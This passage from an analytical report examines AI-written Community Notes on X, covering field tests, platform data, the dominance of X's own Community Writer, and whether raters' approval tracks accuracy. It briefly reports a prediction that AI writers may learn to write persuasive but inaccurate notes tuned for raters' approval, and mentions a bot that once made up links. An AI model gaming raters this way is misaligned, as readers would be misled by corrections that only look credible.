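Out of 100 comparisons, about 71 were ties, the AI note won 16 and the human note won 13. We can use these results to check the size of the effect. Few raters choose "somewhat helpful", so most wins and losses must be a full point, from "not helpful" to "helpful" or the reverse. If all of them were, the AI notes' average lead would be (15.8 − 13.2)/100, or about 0.026, a quarter of the advantage among centrist raters. Part of the difference arises because the comparison includes raters from the whole spectrum, and the advantage is smaller towards the edges. The comparison also gives more weight to posts with many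 notes and many raters. Still, when the same people judged both notes, they preferred the AI's only slightly.

The results were similar for X's actual scores. Li and Bakker matched 1,020 pairs of notes on the same posts, and the AI note scored higher in 52.3% of them, which is within the range of chance. When they weighted each post equally, so that posts with many pairs didn't dominate, the figure fell to 46.4%. Late arrival may have hurt the AI notes' scores, as it did their statuses.

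Nearly half of the AI notes were on posts that no person had annotated, and these posts could have been easier. Limiting the comparison to posts with both AI and human notes reduced the AI notes' advantage among centrist raters only slightly, from 0.104 to 0.096.

### Sources, tags and topics

The reasons raters ticked for their ratings give some idea of what they liked. They judged the AI notes to have better sources and less bias than the human-written notes, and called the two kinds incorrect about equally often. But they ticked "not needed" more often for the AI notes, at 36.6% against 25.7%. The size of these figures suggests that they are shares of the unhelpful ratings.

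That doesn't necessarily mean more people thought the AI notes were unnecessary. Averaged over the three groups of raters, about 16% of ratings of AI notes were unhelpful, compared with 25% for human notes. Multiplying these figures by the shares of unhelpful ratings that cited "not needed" gives about six such complaints per 100 ratings for both kinds of note. The AI notes therefore seem to have mainly drawn fewer complaints of other kinds. Better wording and sources can prevent complaints about bias, but they won't satisfy a rater who thinks the post shouldn't have a note at all.

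AI notes linked more often than human notes to Reuters (7.7% compared with 1.6%), the BBC (4.2% compared with 1.1%) and the fact-checking site Snopes (3.9% compared with 0.7%). People cited X itself more often, in 18.7% of their notes compared with 4.2% of AI notes. Human notes that linked to X got better ratings than other human notes, perhaps because the linked post was often the original source of a claim or picture. AI notes that linked to X were rated no better than other AI notes.

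AI notes were also longer, at about 36 words against 27, and had slightly more links. These differences explain only a small part of the result. When the researchers adjusted for length, number of links, reading difficulty and tone, the advantage among centrist raters fell from 0.104 to 0.088.

At least 2.6% of the human notes linked to an answer by the chatbot Grok, and volunteers may have used a chatbot for others without disclosing it. The study therefore compares an automated writer with volunteers who have access to similar tools, rather than with people working unaided.

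The advantage varied a good deal by topic:

| Topic | AI advantage among centrist raters |
|---|---|
| Health and medicine | 0.170 |
| Conspiracy theories and pseudoscience | 0.145 |
| Politics and elections | 0.113 |
| Geopolitics and international conflicts | 0.074 |
| AI-generated content | 0.031 |

Li and Bakker attribute this to the available evidence. Health claims and conspiracy theories usually have authoritative sources that a search can find, while recognising a generated image takes tools that this writer lacked. The result for AI-generated content could be due to chance, and the topic estimates in general are rough. On posts with both kinds of note, the advantage on health fell to 0.117 and was no longer statistically significant. The figure for politics, where notes most often fail, is less encouraging than it looks because it applies to raters in the centre, who are not the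 ones that keep political notes from appearing.

### The AI label

Raters on X could see that AI had written a note, which may have affected their ratings. Research on news suggests that such labels often make readers more skeptical. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews experiments in which people found headlines with an AI label less accurate, whether or not AI had written them. In one experiment with longer texts, readers trusted labelled articles less even though they considered them accurate and fair. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label on a representative sample of UK adults and found that it made content seem less accurate, although the earlier experiments reviewed in the paper had mixed results.

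If the same happens on X, the field test understates how much raters would like the notes themselves. But raters on X also choose which notes to rate. People who dislike AI may skip AI notes, which would make the notes look better, or seek them out to vote them down. The label could also explain the weak result on the right, if right-leaning raters object to it more. But those raters may just as well trust Reuters and the BBC less, or disagree with the writer about which posts mislead. The data can't separate these explanations because the label appeared on all the AI notes and only on them.

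The Supernotes experiment hid who wrote the notes, so the difference between the two studies' results might be due to the author label. Both studies used the same rating scale.

| | Supernotes, no label | Field test, AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of human notes | 0.58 | 0.785 (centrist raters) |
| AI advantage in ratings | 0.17 | 0.104 (centrist raters) |
| AI advantage in helpfulness score | 0.08 | 0.019 (raters who judged every note) |
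| AI note preferred | 75.2% | 54.4%, not counting ties |

The AI did better in the laboratory on every measure, but part of the difference in ratings comes from how high the human notes already scored. A note can't score above 1, so Supernotes could improve on the human notes by at most 0.42, and they achieved 40% of that. In the field, centrist raters already gave human notes 0.785, so the AI writer could add at most 0.215, and it achieved 48% of that. Measured this way, the AI writer did at least as well with centrist raters as Supernotes did with a mixed group. With raters at +0.5, it achieved only 5% of the possible improvement.

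The preferences are not directly comparable either. Participants in the experiment by De and colleagues chose between two notes, while raters on X rated each note separately. The gap in helpfulness scores is harder to attribute to differences in method, because both studies had only a few ratings per note.

The label is only one of many possible causes. The Supernotes experiment also used only drafts and posts with high predicted scores. Its rival notes had not yet reached helpful status, whereas 18% of the human notes in the field test eventually did. A proper test of the label would require showing the same note to some raters with the label and to others without it, which neither study did.

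The label and the results also apply to one AI writer. Li and Bakker developed their prompts over about a month and used models from 2025. They warn that other AI writers may have different strengths.

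## What public data show about AI notes across the platform

Li and Bakker's field test covered one AI writer, but X's public data include notes from all of them. AI notes went from almost none in September 2025 to more than half of all visible notes in June 2026. The data provide much weaker evidence about what volunteers would have written without the AI.

### Growth from September 2025 to June 2026

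The longest of the studies, by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, covers 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and 23 March 2026. By then X had approved 27 AI accounts, and 24 of them had written a total of 31,464 notes. Their output grew from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reported that an AI writer under the pseudonym Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than any other contributor.

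| Source | Period | Whose notes | Share of all notes | Share of helpful notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts | – | 5–10% a day |
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to 23 March 2026 | All AI accounts | 7.4% | 13.9% |
| Indicator | Spring 2026 | All AI accounts | – | About 23% |
| Indicator | First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | – | 50.3% |
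| Miller and colleagues | 2–29 June 2026 | Community Writer only | 41% | 52% |

The May and June figures leave out some AI writers, so the full AI share was higher. In June, 59% of the posts with a helpful note had one by an AI writer. When Indicator launched a public tracker of the AI share in spring 2026, it expected the share to reach 50% by December, but that happened in May.

These figures count a note as AI-written only if it came from an account in X's programme for AI writers. A note that a volunteer pastes from a chatbot counts as human-written, so the true share of AI-written notes is probably higher.

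### Success rates and the choice of posts

R Street found that 18.0% of AI notes had helpful status, compared with 8.9% of human notes. The AI notes did better in every main topic category, including the contentious ones.

| Topic of the note | AI notes with helpful status | Human notes with helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| Satire and jokes | 25.9% | 6.6% |
| Celebrities and entertainment | 22.2% | 11.2% |
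| Politics | 15.8% | 5.7% |
| War and conflict | 13.2% | 7.1% |

R Street concludes from this that AI writers can get corrections shown on divisive subjects where volunteers have struggled. But the two groups mostly worked on different posts. AI writers pick the more promising posts from those users have flagged, while volunteers can write about anything. For instance, many volunteers' notes warn of cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers rarely write about.

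People can also write notes saying that a post is *not* misleading, and 17.6% of human notes did so. X's interface doesn't let AI writers submit such notes. Even if none of these human notes reached helpful status, excluding them would raise the human rate only from 8.9% to 10.8% (8.9/0.824), so they explain only a small part of the gap.

The choice of posts probably explains much more. In the field test by Li and Bakker, where people and the AI wrote about the same posts, 18% of the human notes had helpful status. That is twice the platform-wide rate for people and the same rate R Street found for AI notes. A cautious AI writer had picked these posts, so they may have been unusually easy, but AI writers across the platform also pick their posts.

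R Street tries to isolate quality with a second measure, the "verdict success rate", which is the share of notes with helpful status among those that raters have decided on. The rate was 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human notes, a gap of about 20 points. In the field test, the same formula gives 92% for the AI and 81% for people, a gap of 11 points. About half of the difference therefore remains when both write about the same posts, at least for that one AI writer.

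This fits the field test's finding that raters reject AI notes less often. But the measure leaves out undecided notes, which are the large majority. Many are undecided because raters split along political lines. A writer can also improve its rate by deleting notes that are about to fail.

The success rate of AI notes seems to have fallen as their number grew. It was 18.0% in the R Street data, and De and colleagues found 14.1% for notes written between February and early May 2026. In June, the Community Writer earned helpful status on about 3,640 of roughly 40,000 submissions, or 9%. The real decline could be smaller, because the June figure includes notes that the system later deleted and the earlier figures may not. Still, one would expect some decline once AI writers have covered the most obvious posts and move on to those that fewer users have flagged.

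Miller and colleagues also compare the Community Writer with other AI writers. Among notes that had been deleted, had a status or had at least ten ratings, the Community Writer's notes reached helpful status more often, but the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.037). The comparison doesn't adjust for which feeds the writers used. The other AI writers took 95% of their posts from the two smaller feeds, where a larger share of posts need a note, so the comparison may understate how well the Community Writer does.

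### Growth in helpful notes and the human contribution

Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes reaching helpful status each day rose by 86% after AI writers joined. They compared the four weeks before 1 September 2025 with the four weeks before 20 September 2026, counting notes by both people and AI.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI writers from everything else that changed. X was working on its scoring method during that year, and the second period fell during the campaign for the US midterm elections, which may have brought more posts that needed notes. The figure could also understate what AI writers added if human writing was already declining, because the total would have fallen without them.

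Indicator reported in October 2025 that the number of people writing notes each month had mostly fallen that year. Of those who started writing in the first half of 2023, only 29% were still active two years later. AI writers had barely started by then, so they can't have caused the decline.

Grok may have drawn some people away from Community Notes earlier, because users can ask it to check a post instead of waiting for a note. Users did so in 447,083 posts between March and September 2025, according to Indicator. Indicator also describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou suggesting that this demand could affect the popularity of Community Notes.

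R Street argues that AI notes add to human writing rather than displace it, because people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew. That is reasonable evidence for the period up to March, during which AI accounts wrote at most about an eighth of the notes in any month, but weaker evidence for the months since. The number of human-written notes can also stay steady while writers leave, if those who stay write more.

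People wrote all the helpful notes in the first period because there were no AI writers. If that total is set at 100 a day, the 86% increase brings it to 186 a year later. If people still wrote 100 of these, AI notes made up the other 86, or 46% of the total. If the AI share was above 46%, fewer human notes reached helpful status than before.

| AI share of helpful notes in September 2026 | Helpful notes by people, if there were 100 a day in August 2025 |
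|---|---|
| 40% | 112 |
| 46% | 100 |
| 52% | 89 |
| 59% | 76 |

In June the Community Writer alone wrote 52% of helpful notes, and 59% of posts with a helpful note had one written by an AI. If the AI share was similar in September, the number of helpful notes written by people had fallen by between a tenth and a quarter. The number of helpful AI notes would then have risen by more than the total, offsetting that fall.

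The June data suggest a similar fall. R Street's 35,118 helpful human notes average about 172 a day over the period. The Community Writer had about 3,640 helpful notes in June. If those were 52% of the total, all other writers together had about 3,360 in 28 days, or 120 a day, and some of those writers were also AI accounts. The two studies may count slightly differently, and one month may be unusual, but rounding is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

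However, people may still be writing nearly as many notes as before, with fewer of them succeeding. The Community Writer made 41% of proposals, so everyone else proposed about 58,000 notes in those 28 days, or roughly 62,000 a month. Even without the other AI writers' notes, this is probably not far below the earlier human range. One possible reason fewer human notes succeed is that the Community Writer often proposes a note first, and a later note on the same post collects fewer ratings.

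Miller and colleagues base their own case that AI notes are additive on which posts get notes. The posts that had a helpful note in June break down as follows:

| Who proposed notes on the post | Share of posts with a helpful note |
|---|---|
| Only AI writers | 42% |
| Only people | 30% |
| Both, and an AI note reached helpful status | 17% |
| Both, and only human notes reached helpful status | 11% |

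The last two rows follow from the published figures by subtraction. Human writers still matter a good deal. Without their notes, 41% of these posts would have had no helpful note, unless AI writers had done better in their absence.

The 42% in the first row is harder to interpret. Miller and colleagues think that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write another. If so, some of them would have written a note if there had been no AI note, and the AI note replaced a human one. AI notes are purely additive only on posts that no one would otherwise have written about. In the field test, nearly half of the posts that the AI wrote about had no human note, but there too the AI note may have discouraged people from writing one.

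X could settle this by keeping AI writers away from a random 5% of flagged posts for a few weeks and counting how many get a helpful human note. If the share was much higher among those posts than among the rest, AI notes were replacing human ones. Some posts would go without a correction during the test. The Community Writer's team already randomises some of its submissions, so the method would be familiar.

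Readers can benefit when an AI note replaces a human one, for example if it appears three hours earlier, and the volunteer can write about something else. The Community Writer's helpful notes received 55% of all views of helpful notes in June, slightly more than their share of those notes. Miller and colleagues attribute the difference to speed. But if volunteers stop writing because their notes are no longer shown, they may stop rating notes too.

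### The saving in ratings

In June, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, about the minimum for helpful status, so it matters how many ratings each writer's notes take up. The Community Writer received 22% of all ratings and produced 52% of the helpful notes. R Street had found a similar advantage for AI writers in general. Across all their notes, AI writers received 304 ratings for each note that reached helpful status, while human writers received 908.

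These ratios combine how often notes succeed with how many ratings the average note receives. The published figures are enough to separate the two.

| | AI notes compared with human notes, to March 2026 | Community Writer compared with all other writers, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of notes with helpful status | 2.0 times as high | 1.6 times as high |
| Ratings per note | 0.67 times as many | 0.41 times as many |
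| Ratings per helpful note | 0.33 times as many | 0.26 times as many |

In the earlier data, most of the saving in ratings per helpful note came from the higher success rate. In June, most of it came from the low number of ratings per note, which was partly due to early deletion. Suppose a writer proposes 100 notes that would each get 50 ratings, and 10 of them reach helpful status. That is 5,000 ratings, or 500 per helpful note. If software deletes 50 of the unsuccessful notes after five ratings each, the total falls to 2,750, or 275 per helpful note, although the writing is no better.

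Deleting hopeless notes saves volunteers the time they would have spent rating them, but deleting hopeless human notes would save ratings too. Miller and colleagues simulate how their deletion model would affect other writers' notes.

Part of the difference may also come from which posts the notes are on. The Community Writer works on many posts that only one user has flagged, and notes on obscure posts get few ratings whether or not they are deleted. Human notes on a bitter political argument may collect hundreds of ratings and still remain undecided. Neither case is much evidence of how many ratings a given note needs.

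Volunteers also spend a lot of time on AI notes they consider pointless, such as one that correctly identified a meme character under a post that was only a joke. In the R Street data, raters ticked "note not needed" in 277,282 of the 1.72 million ratings of AI notes, or about 16%. The share was roughly 6% in the field test, where the AI writer had instructions to decline when in doubt, so operators can probably reduce the problem.

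R Street values the AI writers' work at between $577,000 and $3.4 million. It appears to price every AI note at 20 minutes to two hours of a professional's time, including the 82% without helpful status. Counting only the 5,673 notes with helpful status gives about $104,000 to $625,000. R Street also values the time volunteers spent rating AI notes at $646,500, but subtracts only $103,500, for ratings that called a note unnecessary. If only notes with helpful status are counted and all rating time is subtracted, the volunteer time used was worth more than the professional time saved. None of these figures includes the value of corrections to readers, which is presumably the reason for having the programme.

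The study also estimates that 6,193 (88%) of the 7,040 AI notes with too few ratings for a decision would reach helpful status if more people rated them. This looks far too optimistic because it assumes that these notes would do as well as those already decided, when many notes stay undecided however many people rate them. Among the field test's AI notes with at least 30 ratings, only 28% had helpful status. At that rate, about 2,000 of the 7,040 notes would become visible.

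It is less clear how the total load on raters has changed. From September to March, people and AI together proposed about 2,100 notes a day, which received an average of 79 ratings each. By June there were about 3,500 proposals a day. If the total number of ratings had stayed the same, the average would have dropped to about 47. That would still be well above the minimum of ten, but a few notes on famous posts receive a large share of the ratings and raise the average. The median AI note in De and colleagues' data had only 12 ratings, so half of the AI notes were already near or below the minimum.

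### Who runs the largest accounts

X assigns contributors random names, usually of birds, so the public data show how much each account writes but not who owns it. Some operators identify themselves. Mahadevan, in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, describes the daily work of a bot called Kind Raspberry Chickadee, which looks for evidence in professional fact-checks, government data and news reports, and writes no notes on most of the posts it reads.

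For a while, observers thought that small operators typically ran the AI writers. In May 2026, Indicator wrote that power over Community Notes was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". In June, an R Street press release quoted the researcher who wrote its study as saying that "small-scale operators" had deployed the most productive AI writers, but the study itself says the operators' identities are unknown.

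Miller and colleagues reported very different results in their September paper. X's own Community Writer, which uses several accounts, wrote 52% of all helpful notes in June. Since 59% of posts with a helpful note had one by an AI writer, AI writers run by others probably wrote less than a tenth of the helpful notes in total.

X therefore probably ran several of the eight accounts that Indicator counted in May. If hobbyists had written most of that 50.3%, their share would have had to collapse within a few weeks, just as the Community Writer's share rose to more than half of the total. Anyone can check this, because the Community Writer's published code lists the accounts the team has used, and the public data show each account's output.

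Contributions to Community Notes have always been uneven. Indicator found that in 2024 the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful notes, and the top 7.5% wrote half. But those authors were many separate people with their own interests and blind spots, while the Community Writer is one system under one owner. Any weakness it has in a language or subject may affect half of the visible notes. If X changes its prompts or switches it off, half of the supply changes the same day.

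X replies that its writer has no special position. Miller and colleagues stress that it uses the public interface and follows the same entry, quota and scoring rules as all other writers. Keith Coleman told Indicator in May that people "clearly value" AI notes, citing the growing number that appear.

This answers the charge that X is indirectly publishing its own notes, since volunteers approved every one and could have rejected any of them. Coleman's argument is weaker because the number of visible AI notes depends on how many are submitted as well as on how much people like them. A system that submits notes on 40,000 posts in four weeks will have many visible notes even if only 9% succeed.

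Anyone may enter the programme under the same rules, but most of the AI notes readers see come from the company that owns the platform, so the system is not decentralised. The team behind the Community Writer also decides which posts enter the feeds, what record a writer needs for the larger feeds and how the quota formula works. It may do this fairly, but a change that favoured its own system would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary improvement.

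The same conflict of interest affects proposals for reform. R Street recommends that X direct raters towards notes by writers with high success rates, to make better use of scarce ratings. With X's own Community Writer producing 41% of all proposals, this could send volunteers to X's notes first, though when the study appeared it looked like a way to reward the best independent bots. Reserving some ratings for new writers and human writers would reduce that risk, but some of those ratings would go to weaker notes.

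## Whether raters' approval tracks accuracy

AI notes often earn helpful status, but that status reflects only what raters thought of a note. Raters can approve a false note, so that everyone sees it, or leave an accurate one hidden. X's scoring is designed to be cautious, which makes the first error less common and the second more common.

Most research on AI notes measures neither error. R Street's study bases its success rates on raters' verdicts. Miller and colleagues report ratings, statuses and views, and when they call Community Notes accurate, they cite a 2024 study of human-written notes. Singh and colleagues did have an AI judge score the facts in GitSearch's notes, but by how well they agreed with a human note that had helpful status. A correct AI note would therefore have lost points for contradicting a false note that raters had approved.

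### Approved health notes and their sources

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Crowd*, looked for mistaken approvals among notes on health. They used English-language notes written before August 2025, when X had no official AI note writers. They found 634 notes with not-helpful status whose links still worked, and sampled the same number with helpful status. Their system, CrowdNotes+, puts each note through three checks, and a note that fails one goes no further:

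1. **Relevance.** OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads the post and a passage from each source the note cites. At least one passage must help readers assess the post.
2. **Correctness.** GPT-4.1 compares the note with the same passages. The note fails if it distorts any of them, for example by exaggerating or leaving out a qualification.
3. **Helpfulness.** HealthJudge, a small medical model trained on raters' past verdicts, predicts whether the note gives readers useful context.

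The order matters because good writing can't make up for a bad source if the source is checked first.

| | Notes with helpful status | Notes with not-helpful status |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 634 | 634 |
| Passed relevance | 566 (89%) | 453 (71%) |
| Also passed correctness | 477 (75%) | 281 (44%) |
| Also passed helpfulness | 464 (73%) | 35 (6%) |

X's raters had approved all the notes in the first column, but 170 of those notes failed. On this account, the raters were wrong and the models identified their mistakes. Wu and colleagues conclude that voters often mistake fluent writing for factual accuracy.

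In one case, a post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. Raters approved a note that linked to general information about heart disease, which didn't mention vaccines. Two experts also reviewed the 89 approved notes that had passed the relevance check but failed on correctness. They found claims the source didn't support, distorted or selectively chosen details, and conclusions that went beyond the evidence.

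This is fairly good evidence that raters overlook weak sourcing, but the explanation about fluency is more of a guess. The study didn't measure how fluent the notes were, or compare a polished and a clumsy version of the same note. Raters may not open the links, or they may already know that the post is false. Another study, *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, suggests that raters do care which outlets a note cites. But they can approve of a note because it cites a respected outlet, even if the linked page doesn't support the note.

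A larger problem is that CrowdNotes+ defines "correctness" as agreement with the cited sources rather than truth. A note saying that the American Heart Association never issued such a warning would be true even if the page it linked to didn't support it, and a note that faithfully repeated a false article would count as correct.

The check can also fail human-written notes that their sources do support. GPT-4.1 is given only one passage of roughly 400 words from each source, which software picks because it resembles the post. If the supporting sentence is elsewhere on the page, the note looks unsupported. Notes with more sources also have more chances to fail, and the approved notes had about two each. If GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected 5% of passages, about 10% of notes with two sources would fail by mistake (1 − 0.95²).

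Three graduate students reviewed 100 of GPT-4.1's decisions on relevance and 100 on correctness, and agreed with all but one. But they saw the model's reasoning and read only the short passages it was given, so they couldn't have found support elsewhere on the page. Wu and his co-authors call this review a sanity check. *Better with Experience* (2026), a later paper on AI-written health notes, uses the same AI judges, so any errors the students couldn't catch would affect its results too.

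### Notes by fifteen models

Wu and his co-authors also had fifteen language models write notes on the same posts. In one setting, the models used the sources that the human writer had cited. In the other, they searched for their own, but could use only the same number of sources and nothing published after the human note.

On posts where raters had approved the human note, notes by OpenAI's o3 passed all three checks 87% of the time with the human writer's sources and 92% with its own. The human notes passed 73% of the time. Small models often did worse than people. Ministral-8B's notes passed 44% of the time when it did its own search.

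These comparisons favour the models, because GPT-4.1 checked their notes against the same passages they had used to write them. A volunteer who had read the whole page could be marked down for using a different part of it. The results are even less informative for posts where raters had rejected the human note. On those posts, 70% of o3's notes passed when it used its own sources, compared with 6% of the human notes. But HealthJudge was trained on raters' verdicts, and the published counts imply that its training data included at least 434 of those 634 rejected notes.

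A blind comparison by people is more convincing. Three annotators compared o3's notes with human notes on 100 posts and preferred o3's 87% of the time. X's raters had rejected half of the human notes. Even if o3 won every comparison with a rejected note, it must have won at least 74% of the comparisons with approved notes. For GPT-4.1, which won 77% overall, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 54%.

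Strong models can therefore probably write better-sourced health notes than volunteers do, but they still make mistakes in choosing evidence. On a post praising Kenya's new health insurance scheme, o3 cited a general overview, while the human writer found reports of delays that disrupted care. X's raters never voted on these AI notes, so the experiment can't show whether they would approve the good ones and reject the bad ones.

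### What medical experts found

Experts who checked the claims themselves found far fewer errors in human notes. In a study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2024, a team led by John Ayers of the University of California San Diego examined a random sample of 205 notes on COVID-19 vaccines, written between December 2022 and December 2023. An infectious disease physician and a virologist took part in the review.

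According to the Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, 97.5% of the 205 notes sampled were entirely accurate, 2% were partly accurate because they addressed questions that scientists still debated, and 0.5% were inaccurate. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that the reviewers agreed on accuracy in 96% of cases before discussing their differences. They rated 7% of the sources, such as blogs and tabloids, as low in credibility.

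In CrowdNotes+, 157 of 634 approved health notes, or a quarter, failed on relevance or correctness. This can be reconciled with the *JAMA* finding if most of the failed notes were true and only badly sourced. If the *JAMA* figure held for the 634 notes, about 16 would be less than entirely accurate. Even if all 16 were among the 157 that failed, the other 141, or 90% of the failed notes, would be accurate. This is only a rough estimate, because the two studies cover different topics and years.

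Wu and his co-authors propose verifying a note's relevance and correctness before anyone judges its helpfulness. If X used their checks to block notes automatically, it might hide nine accurate notes for every inaccurate one it stopped. Warning the writer that the link doesn't seem to support the claim would do less harm, because the writer could find a better source.

The *JAMA* result is the best evidence that helpful notes are usually accurate, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI notes. The sample predates X's AI writers, and the notes mostly dealt with what one of the study's authors called "obvious misinformation". Ayers told The Washington Times (2024) that Community Notes might work less well on political posts, where the facts are more debatable. It is also unclear from the university's summary whether every sampled note had helpful status. If some didn't, the result partly reflects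 how careful the writers were and is weaker evidence about the raters.

AI notes might contain fewer errors than human notes because the models search more thoroughly. They might also contain more errors that raters miss, because developers select and train AI writers for raters' approval. At the *JAMA* rate, about 90 of the Community Writer's roughly 3,640 helpful notes in June 2026 would not have been entirely accurate, but nobody knows whether the real number was closer to 10 or to 500.

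### False drafts that raters stopped

Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), an analysis of eight AI accounts, provides some direct evidence of AI errors. The researchers found numerous AI notes that were wrong or missed crucial context. One called Donald Trump a "private citizen" during his second term, and another said his presidency ended in 2021. Raters kept both notes from appearing.

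The analysis also found that, among notes with a decision, raters had approved AI notes about as often as human ones. But some bots did much better than others, so an average over all AI writers may hide one that is often wrong.

The most damaging false draft in the analysis never became a visible note because raters never gave it helpful status. In October 2025, the broadcaster MSNBC posted a video of large crowds at a "No Kings" protest in Boston. The AI writer Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note saying that the video was from 2017. The video was from that month's protest, according to the BBC and NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sources. Screenshots of the draft spread anyway. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it, which he later deleted, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation. The bot eventually corrected itself.

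Keeping a draft from the public therefore doesn't make it harmless, and this matters more as AI writers produce more drafts. A label across every undecided draft might help because it would also appear in screenshots, although people could crop it out.

Examples like these can show that raters catch some false notes, but not what share they catch. Reporters find the errors that a careful reader can recognise, and raters are likely to recognise the same ones, so the examples can be misleading. Suppose AI writers propose 100 false notes, of which 80 contain crude errors, such as naming the wrong president, and 20 make a plausible claim but misread a technical source.

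| | Crude errors | Plausible errors |
|---|---|---|
| False notes proposed | 80 | 20 |
| Stopped by raters | 76 | 2 |
| Shown to everyone | 4 | 18 |

A reporter who can recognise only the crude errors would conclude that raters stop 95% of false notes (76 of 80). The true share is 78%, and most of the false notes on display contain errors the reporter can't recognise. Li and colleagues predict that AI writers will learn to write notes of this kind, which are persuasive but inaccurate. In the field test, raters ticked "incorrect" about equally often for AI and human notes, but this finding has the same weakness, because raters tick it only for errors they notice.

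Additional reviewers may still miss the same errors. If two people check the same notes independently, statisticians can estimate the total number of errors from how many both found. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, so the second reviewer's 15 are probably about half of the total, or about 30. But if both reviewers tend to miss the same plausible errors, the real total is higher. Reviewers with different knowledge, such as a virologist and a statistician, are therefore more useful than two general readers.

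### Accurate notes that stay hidden

Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several election cycles, built the bot whose notes on body odour did so well with raters. Her October 2026 account shows how an accurate correction can fail before and after a model writes it.

The bot looks for posts about US elections on which users have requested a note. Several models then sort the posts, look for evidence, draft notes and check one another's work. DiResta reads and approves each note before it goes to raters. Her bot is therefore more closely supervised than X's automated Community Writer, but her approval doesn't independently prove that the notes are accurate.

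Claims about opening hours, ballot deadlines or identification rules are fairly easy to check on official websites. Rumours about a particular event are much harder to check. If a video seems to show an election worker destroying ballots, the bot has to work out where and when someone filmed it and what actually happened, and at first perhaps only a few local officials know.

Those officials may answer quickly, but often on sites that block bots. An official might explain the video on Facebook, where any volunteer could find it, but the bot has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker repeats the explanation on a page it can open. The delay is likely to be worst on election day, because the people with the facts are busy running the election.

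During the 2020 election, the US cybersecurity agency CISA ran a "Rumor Control" website that answered viral claims quickly. The agency was in contact with local officials and had staff to write up what those officials knew. A similar site that allowed automated access would help AI writers more than a better language model would, because a model can't find an answer that nobody has published.

A note needs raters' approval even when the evidence for it is good. In June 2026, a rumour spread that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The rumour began with a screenshot of the Associated Press website taken while the count was updating. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement disputed the claim of fraud, and fact-checkers soon published explanations. People and AI writers proposed about fifty notes, but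 none became visible.

Readers need only one good note under a post. If fifty writers propose nearly the same note, X can hide 49 of them without loss, so a low success rate per note can exaggerate how often readers miss a correction. A better measure is the share of posts for which someone wrote an accurate note but readers never saw one.

DiResta finds that people often reject even well-established facts that are inconvenient for their side. Some raters call notes stating such facts opinions, even when the wording is neutral. She also cites a July 2026 *Science Advances* study of 1.9 million notes from 13 countries. The researchers found that the system regularly failed to show corrections on polarising subjects, including elections, and attributed this to the consensus algorithm itself.

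Other developers expect the same. Mahadevan, whose bot also focuses on US politics, predicts that it will probably get a low helpfulness rating. The bot writes a note only if its evidence directly addresses the post's claim. It may cite only links from actual search results, a rule Mahadevan added after an earlier version made up links. These precautions should reduce false notes, but they don't make raters more likely to agree.

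In the CrowdNotes+ data, 281 of the 634 health notes that raters rejected were relevant and faithful to their sources. Some of these rejections were reasonable, since a faithful note can answer a claim that the post never made or correct an obvious joke. Of the 30,791 health notes that Wu and his co-authors collected, 87.9% had no decision.

### The study that is missing

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have asked experts to check a representative sample of AI notes with helpful status. For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 fact-checkers, who saw AI note writers as a useful complement to other methods but not a replacement for them. Their opinions about the programme are informed, but the interviews didn't test the accuracy of the notes.

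A suitable study would draw random samples of AI and human notes with helpful status, matched by topic and date. Two experts, without knowing who wrote each note, would answer separate questions about whether its claims are true, whether its sources support them, and whether it leaves out something that would change a reader's conclusion. A third expert would settle disagreements. For political notes, the experts should have different political views. They would need archived copies of the sources and would have to distinguish what was known at the time from what came out later.

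The sample would have to be much larger than the one in *JAMA*. Suppose 2.5% of human notes are inaccurate in some way, and the researchers want to detect whether the rate for AI notes is twice as high. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of notes needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.025 × 0.975 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.025)² ≈ 900

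The Community Writer alone produces enough helpful notes for this in about a week. If two experts each spent 20 minutes on every note, reviewing the 1,800 notes would take about 1,200 hours in total. Paying for that time would be expensive for a university team, but not for a platform that shows these notes to millions of people.

To measure how many accurate notes stay hidden, the experts would also have to check undecided and rejected notes, again without knowing their status. The researchers could then compare how often accurate and inaccurate notes on the same subject reach helpful status. If accurate notes on vaccines reached it three times as often as inaccurate ones, but accurate notes on elections hardly more often, X would know that raters' approval is a poor guide to accuracy on elections.

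Experts can miss plausible errors too, so a laboratory test would also be useful. Researchers could insert mistakes into accurate notes, some crude and some subtle, then ask recruited raters from across the political spectrum to judge them. Knowing where the mistakes were, the researchers could count how many nobody noticed. Running this test on X would mean deliberately proposing false notes to raters there, and screenshots of those drafts could spread as the one about the Boston protest did.

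## Experiments in which AI drafts statements for divided groups

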